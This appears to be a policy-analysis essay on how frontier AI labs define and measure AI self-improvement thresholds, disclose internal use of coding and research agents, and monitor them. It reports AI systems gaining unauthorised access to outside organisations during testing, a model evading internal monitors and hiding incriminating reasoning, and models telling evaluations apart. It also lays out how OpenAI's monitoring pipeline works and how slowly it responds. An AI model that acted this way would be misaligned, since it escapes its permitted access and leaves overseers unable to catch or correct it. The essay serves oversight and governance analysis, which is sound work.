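OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model that reaches Critical.

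The Critical definition is also vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* asks how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a model that already beats people at narrow tasks. Claude sped up small training programs 52-fold, which is superhuman in the narrow sense, but Anthropic found large gaps in its research judgement.

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine) rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace, because even if agents write code twice as fast, the supply of chips still limits experiments.

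The pace must be double both what the company would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

Crossing the threshold would not force Anthropic to stop its research agents. The policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as guarding against misuse by insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. But it promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched.

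Google DeepMind can confirm that a model has reached its acceleration level only after progress has sped up. The company's 2025 framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced AI research levels. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Under the framework, a research agent could need one even if it were only used inside the company.

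Another entry in Anthropic's policy comes closer to a rule about use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects this entry to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The training grader has that opportunity if its scores shape the next model, so it might fall under this entry long before its underlying model could replace a single researcher.

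### How the companies moved the lines

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI scaling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted.

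Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, so the company no longer has to show that its models fall below one, which it was finding hard to do. However, the new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. These reports must cover any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

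The rewrite weakened the consequences of reaching a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds in its policy that if only the careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

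Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. In April 2026 it clarified that the doubling refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved a year's progress but research agents brought it back to normal, half of that year's progress would depend on the agents, yet the threshold would not be crossed.

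Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a flat trend gives no particular reason to expect it. This is a sensible way to test whether progress is about to accelerate out of control, but a poor way to test how much a lab depends on its agents. That dependence matters if an agent is sabotaging the work or making systematic mistakes. Anthropic also writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

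OpenAI has also changed its scale. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels while keeping self-improvement among the risks it tracks. As a result, a model that speeds up research noticeably, but by less than a mid-career engineer would, has no level of its own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

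### The five tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, describes one such assessment. OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement, which it had introduced with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The debugging test is the closest to daily work in a lab. It consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without hints about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41, which OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High.

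OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay results. It also expects debugging to give early warning of wider research ability, since many of the tasks require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. But the test has only 41 bugs, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. If the bugs are treated as a random sample of all such bugs, the 95% range around Astra's score runs from roughly 63% to 88%. A model just below a threshold could cross it by fixing two or three more bugs.

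In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The score compares its training time with that of the code it started from:

score = (baseline time − trial time) ÷ baseline time, limited to between 0 and 1

If the baseline takes 60 minutes and the agent's version takes 24, the score is the 36 minutes saved divided by 60, or 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would mean cutting the same 60-minute baseline to about 16.6 minutes, or 3.6 times the original speed. A small rise near the top of this scale can represent a large gain in speed, since doubling the speed of the best human solution would raise the score only to about 86%.

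PostTrainBench Lite tests whether an agent can turn a raw pretrained model into one that performs well on a particular benchmark. The agent gets one H100, internet access, a store of datasets and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version. It must choose the training data and method, run the training and learn from intermediate results. OpenAI repeats this for 12 pairings of three small open models with four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The reference is a version of the same model that has already been trained to follow instructions:

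score = (trial result − raw model's result) ÷ (reference result − raw model's result), limited to between 0 and 1

Suppose the raw model gets 20% on a benchmark, the reference gets 70%, and the agent's version gets 55%. The agent has gained 35 of the 50 points between the raw model and the reference, so it scores 0.7. If its version got 80%, the formula would give 1.2, but scores are capped at 1. The test therefore cannot distinguish an agent that matches the reference from one that far surpasses it. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and sets the score to zero if it finds any. Its mistakes can therefore affect the assessment of AI research.

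In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes and speeds up kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips) for OpenAI's own hardware. It must produce correct results without moving the work to another processor or cheating on the benchmark. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 machine-learning competition problems. On each, the agent may see its test result up to three times and improve its solution. OpenAI ranks each answer against strong solutions it generated beforehand with extra computing power.

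Astra did well on kernels and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT. But OpenAI cautioned that success with a small training setup does not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier.

The system card also shows that a lab's internal coding agent could be under strict controls even if its score for AI research was below High. Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy. The company encrypted copies of the model, monitored its work with tools, and initially restricted its use before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

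### Whether any current model has crossed a line

As of early December 2026, no company is publicly known to have declared one of these AI research thresholds crossed. The lack of a known announcement from OpenAI or Google does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 is below its developer's threshold. GPT-6 Astra's debugging score does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, has crossed it. Anyone classifying an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should therefore record "no declared crossing" unless an assessment of that model supports "below the threshold".

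Anthropic's case is better documented and much closer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found the model substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That suggests the model does not meet the first half of Anthropic's threshold, the ability to replace the company's researchers.

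The second half, a doubling of the pace of progress, is in dispute. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

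METR did this review as part of an 11-week examination of the acceleration at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

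On these findings, most of the second test seems to be met, since automation is a plausible main cause and the trend could well continue. It is unclear whether the pace has doubled, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The evidence also comes largely from well-defined tasks.

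Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. His objection has force because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so proof is not required. But the figure of 1.4 gives the company a reasonable basis for doubt. The model may have crossed the threshold, and none of the frameworks has a category for that.

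Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would change less than one might expect from the argument. Any Risk Report with important redactions would need outside review, and Anthropic's conditional promises about delaying development could apply. However, METR already reviews the company's reports, and Anthropic already plans to take most of the other measures.

### How the evidence runs out

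The tests do not stay useful for long. OpenAI replaced its earlier suite because models were close to the maximum score on one test, Monorepo-Bench, and because another, OPQA, contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had also saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

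The companies have sound reasons to replace such tests. A test that every new model passes can't tell those models apart, and Anthropic's policy warns that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or set off alarms too early. But replacing the tests means that nobody can follow one score over several years. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can be compared on the same five tests, but earlier models' results can't be added to that comparison because they come from the old suite.

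Small tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. The NanoGPT task supplies the goal, the measure of success and a single chip, whereas a research team has to decide which problem deserves thousands of chips for a month. METR gave Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task and saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. Small tasks can also understate an agent's usefulness, because an agent that cannot run a large project alone may still save every researcher hours a day. OpenAI's High threshold concerns that kind of help, which none of the five tests measures directly.

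Companies therefore fall back on what their own staff report. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. Their opinion is evidence because they know the work better than any benchmark can represent it, but they also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and its own employees would not meet that standard.

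Outside evaluators depend on company information too. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. This reason is hard to dismiss, since details of how AI speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion.

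OpenAI's self-improvement results have had less outside scrutiny. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator. The GPT-6 Astra card describes outside testing for biology and cybersecurity, but its self-improvement section presents only OpenAI's own five evaluations.

Even an accurate measurement of how fast models are improving would not show the cause. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Claude Mythos Preview's evaluations, reports that the model improved faster than the previous trend and that Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by human researchers, so the threshold for automated research did not apply. Anthropic may have been right, but once agents write the code and run the experiments behind a researcher's discovery, the company has to decide how much of the discovery to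 credit to each. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

### AI development as a restricted use for customers

Anthropic has also treated AI development itself as a use. With Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced safeguards that made the model less helpful with frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In the original wording, quoted on the forum page *System Card*, Anthropic justified the safeguards on the grounds that recent models could accelerate their own development and that it did not want to help those most willing to break its ban on building competing models.

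At first, users would not have been able to see when the restriction applied. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic changed this safeguard. Anthropic provides for restricted requests to fall back to an Opus model.

The restriction shows that a company can define AI development precisely enough to detect at least the clearest cases in ordinary requests. But its stated targets are outsiders who want to build rival models. An Anthropic engineer who asks an internal coding agent to improve a pretraining pipeline is doing the same kind of work with the company's approval.

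## Reading what the labs disclose about internal use

Capability thresholds concern what a model could do. Anyone classifying the coding agent, the research agent or the training grader also needs to know what these systems do in practice, how closely people check their work, and which models they affect. Most of the public evidence comes from two companies. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its engineering and research Claude does. OpenAI has described how it monitors models during training, mostly after incidents in 2026.

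The companies choose what to count and when to publish it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies. In early November 2026, Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and evidence of rapid progress appeals to investors. The figures are still useful because Anthropic published many of their weaknesses with them, often in footnotes.

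### How much code Claude writes

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that reached production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its method misses some lines Claude wrote and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

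The percentage measures who typed the code, which is little evidence of who controlled it. Code counts toward Claude's total whether an engineer specified the change in detail or wrote a single vague sentence. The figure also combines training code with the code behind the company's website, although only training code affects the next model directly. But merged production code is live work, so a lab with numbers like these could hardly argue that its coding agent was still in testing under Article 2(8) of the AI Act.

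Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. If Claude fixes a bug in 100 lines that an engineer would have fixed in 40, Claude's fix counts for more but achieves the same thing.

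Some of the extra code also comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they should not count as four years of labour saved.

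Faster coding also shifts the delay to other parts of the job, because the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and an agent makes that half eight times faster. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56 of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

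An engineer in that example who kept the same mix of work would merge only 1.8 times as much code. A real eightfold rise must therefore reflect even faster writing, more time spent on code, or longer code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ruled out longer code by assuming that each new line was as good and as concise as an old one. Under that assumption, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. Anthropic's caveat casts doubt on the assumption. Kwa adds that some colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

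Evidence about the quality of the code is weaker than evidence about its quantity. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the rate can change when staff assign different tasks. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', though the company acknowledges that not all of them agree.

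Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer, which reads each proposed change, over old changes and found that it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai. That is a real benefit from a check that takes little effort, but the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds. A lab that lets one model review another's training code should not record that review as human oversight.

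### How much research AI does

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate excludes the extra work that inflates the code figure. But respondents had to imagine doing their current job without AI, and people are bad at this. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

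Speed can also increase more than value does. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. For example, an analyst may finish a chart in one day instead of three, but the chart may not matter much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier findings that people overrate AI's help.

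The nonprofit Redwood Research was sceptical of the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It wanted Anthropic to state its own view of the speed-up, using a precise definition, and preferably to let an outside group do the interviewing. Eight months after the poll, Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff informally estimated the gain from internal models at about twelvefold. That estimate rests on the same kind of evidence as the fourfold figure.

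Experiments avoid the problem of self-reports, though each has its own limits. Claude reached a 52-fold speed-up on small training programs, but Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The test still allows a fair comparison between models because they all start from the same code. The April 2026 model's average speed-up was about 17 times that of the May 2025 model.

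In Anthropic's study of research decisions, Claude's 64% success rate came from moments when the researcher had gone off course. Anthropic says in a footnote that it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better than that choice only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten went off course, Claude's suggestion would, at these rates, be better about 24% of the time overall. A research agent with this record would be useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck, but the record would not yet justify taking the researcher out of the decision.

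The experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one comes closest to what the research agent does, because the Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. They reached 97% after 800 hours of running time, while the two humans reached 23% after perhaps 80 hours of work between them. Each agent-hour cost about $22.50 in computing, which is cheap for research labour. But because the agents used about ten times as many hours, the comparison does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

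The problem also suited the agents because it had a known floor and ceiling, which let them score every idea immediately. Many research questions have no such scale. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That result matters most to a lab deciding whether to adopt a research agent's proposal, so any report of the 97% figure should include it.

METR's staff reached a similar conclusion after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

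Cotra reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list many risks in such filings that never materialise, so this falls short of an announcement that the threshold is near. But the statement carries more weight than a staff poll, because a company can face legal claims if a filing misleads investors.

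### What "supervising" GPT-6 Astra's training meant

The best-known disclosure about work like the training grader's is a single sentence from OpenAI. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said that Astra was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI is not known to have explained what "supervising" covered. The supervising models might have scored Astra's answers, watched it for misconduct, or looked for faults in the training run. Anyone assigning a risk tier would want to know which, because only scores change the new model's weights directly.

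OpenAI has described all three to some extent. On finding faults, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, "to monitor and debug the training run" for Codex releases. On scoring, OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning but does not specify how much of the grading models did.

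In guidelines published later that month, OpenAI asks training teams to be able to identify every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, so that they can remove the effects. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists generating data and grading as examples of such uses. For the training grader, this would mean keeping a list of every model that learned from its scores. The list would also show which model the grader affects, and much of the grader's legal status depends on that.

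The monitoring is much better documented. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company describes a system with several stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
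3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up a concern.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

People therefore get involved only after models have raised an alarm, and even if everyone follows the procedure, a model could keep misbehaving for up to an hour after the first detection. This system also may not be what OpenAI meant by supervision, because the company extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after 7 August, less than a month before the release, when much of the training was presumably over.

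The Astra system card reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious explanation is that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support it. Some of the fall could also come from missed misbehaviour, if the flags depend partly on reading Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. The card reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and in tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A lab whose training grader also serves as a monitor should report both how much misconduct the grader flags and how much it misses.

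### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped using or training models several times. These stoppages differed in what stopped and for how long, though news reports often described them all as pauses in AI training.

The first concerned a system much like the research agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says the company gave a limited number of staff a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The disclosure is useful evidence on a legal point because it describes harm-relevant behaviour that appeared only once people were using the model at work.

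The second came after OpenAI models breached Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved.

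On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), makes the pause sound broader than it was. Smaller training runs went ahead, while the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence of alignment.

News reports applied OpenAI's estimate of the new monitoring's overhead more broadly than OpenAI did. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. Fortune described an extra 20% burden on aspects of training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported a 20% increase in computing overhead during development. If monitored work made up a quarter of a lab's computing, OpenAI's figure would raise the total by 5%.

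In September another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The August procedure allows staff half an hour to decide, so deciding to give the order is likely to take far longer than carrying it out.

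### New reviews before staff use

OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before its first, restricted period of staff use. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires such a review, or an authority's approval, before a lab's engineers start working with a new model.

The company also wants a safety case before it starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the training team must write a dissenting report on flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The head of the research division or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist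 then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

These procedures would suit the research agent well, particularly the dissenting report, because its author has no stake in the run going ahead. But OpenAI executives still hold every veto, and OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. The most useful promise for outsiders is that OpenAI will publish its findings after investigating serious misalignment incidents, and readers can check whether it does.

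### What other developers disclose

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have had models exceed their intended limits. Anthropic accidentally gave its models internet access during testing, which let them gain unauthorised access to outside organisations without first breaking out of a sandbox. According to eWeek, Meta also disclosed that a model had accessed real organisations during evaluations.

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not known to have published an account like Anthropic's, which gives figures for coding, research and staff output together. Charnock and colleagues note that Google reports scores on tests of AI research when it releases a model, but these scores measure the model's ability rather than how much work it does inside the company.

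Google and Meta did give an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), as did Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. The report assesses whether agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

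A lack of disclosure is weak evidence about what a company does. A lab that publishes nothing may use agents as heavily as Anthropic, and it may have had incidents that it did not notice. Regulators who rely on published accounts would direct most of their questions to companies that have already disclosed some information.

Even the companies that disclose the most describe models that lag behind the ones their staff use. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clearly visible only when unreleased models are included. Someone who judges a lab's research agent by the lab's best public model will therefore probably underestimate the agent.

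### Scoring two labs against a checklist

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Readers can check a lab's disclosures against the list to see what is missing. The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too, so it would cover all three example systems.

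The table applies eight of the questions to Anthropic and OpenAI. Asterisks mark the four that Charnock and colleagues would put first. The Anthropic scores are based on the company's June article and the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues collected. The OpenAI scores are based on the same collection, the Astra system card and the company's posts from July to November.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
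|---|---|---|
| What tasks do the models do? | Yes: coding, code review and research | Partly: coding, and monitoring and debugging training runs |
| How long do they work without human steering? | Partly: single examples but no typical figure | No |
| What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?* | Partly: describes the automated reviewer but gives no share | No |
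| How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?* | Partly: announced a leap in hacking ability before releasing Mythos | Partly: announced in August that the unreleased Astra might reach Critical |
| What safety measures apply?* | Partly: a 24-hour alignment test before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | Yes: isolation, encryption, monitoring and alignment tests |
| Which behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it respond?* | No | Yes: unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards, with set response times |
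| How has the company stress-tested its safeguards? | Partly: a METR researcher tested some of its monitoring | Partly: tests in which Astra tried to evade monitors |
| What share of internal computing goes to these models? | No | No |

OpenAI does better on the four priority questions, while Anthropic has disclosed more about the work its models do. This count excludes Anthropic's Risk Reports, which could raise its score on monitoring. OpenAI published most of its detail after the Hugging Face breach, so its lead may be due more to that incident than to a general policy of openness.

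For the coding agent, the most important figure missing from the labs' disclosures is the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and that human review cannot keep up, which makes this figure more useful to know. A lab could publish it as a single percentage without revealing anything about its training methods.

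OpenAI's governance rules are in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the compute thresholds set by law. The older *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify what a company reports about its internal models. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks that create a written record. This seems optimistic, since a written record exposes a false statement only if someone later gets enough access to learn the truth.

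### What outside reviewers could check

METR has had more access of this kind than any other group known to have published its findings. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In another three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

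METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the public evidence clearly. METR (2026) was more critical of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that a staff survey supplied little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

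The autumn assessment of Anthropic was the most extensive. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

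Access on these terms depends on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised Anthropic's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this split, and the public still has no independent figure for it.

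## Judging whether this is the most consequential use of AI

By Anthropic's own account, AI writes most of the company's production code and does part of its research. That alone doesn't show how consequential this use is compared with other uses of AI. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, predicts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the automation of AI research and engineering will probably be the field's biggest development of the coming year. Others expect slower and more ordinary effects. Whether lawmakers should give this use its own category depends partly on which view is right.

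### The upstream argument

Using AI to develop AI can affect every other use of AI. A hiring tool, a tutoring program and a medical chatbot may all run on one model, so a mistake in building that model can reach all three. A biased CV-screening system harms people who apply to the employers that use it, while a biased training grader may pass its bias to the finished model and to any CV screener later built on it. If the research agent halves the time to the next model, later products can gain that model's abilities sooner, as can criminals who get access to it.

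Both parts of the argument are conditional. Errors pass into later systems only if the lab's tests miss them, and faster research changes people's lives only if someone uses the new models.

Being upstream of other AI uses is also not enough to make a use the most consequential. Power stations and chip factories are upstream of every AI product too, and nobody proposes to classify them by what those products might do. Using AI to build AI differs because it shapes how the finished model behaves. It can also feed back on itself, since a better model may be better at building models.

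These features are strong in some cases and nearly absent in others. One suggested line of training code hardly shapes the model or speeds up the lab. The upstream argument therefore supports special attention to systems that steer a model's training or run research with little human work, but not treating every autocomplete tool in a lab as more consequential than a system that decides who gets a visa.

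### Three routes to harm

Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants discussed how automated AI research could make AI more dangerous. It could do so by three routes, and a lab could be exposed to one without the others.

One route to serious harm is that flaws or sabotage could pass from an AI system to its successors. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will see fewer results they can understand and have less time to review them. If a grader taught a model to bluff and the lab then used that model as its next grader, the habit might persist for several generations. Such problems could come from an accident, a malicious employee, or an AI system with aims its developers did not intend. Testing should catch many of them, but it is becoming less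 reliable for the worst kind. In a November 2026 study published in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the ability tests, often because a test environment looked fake.

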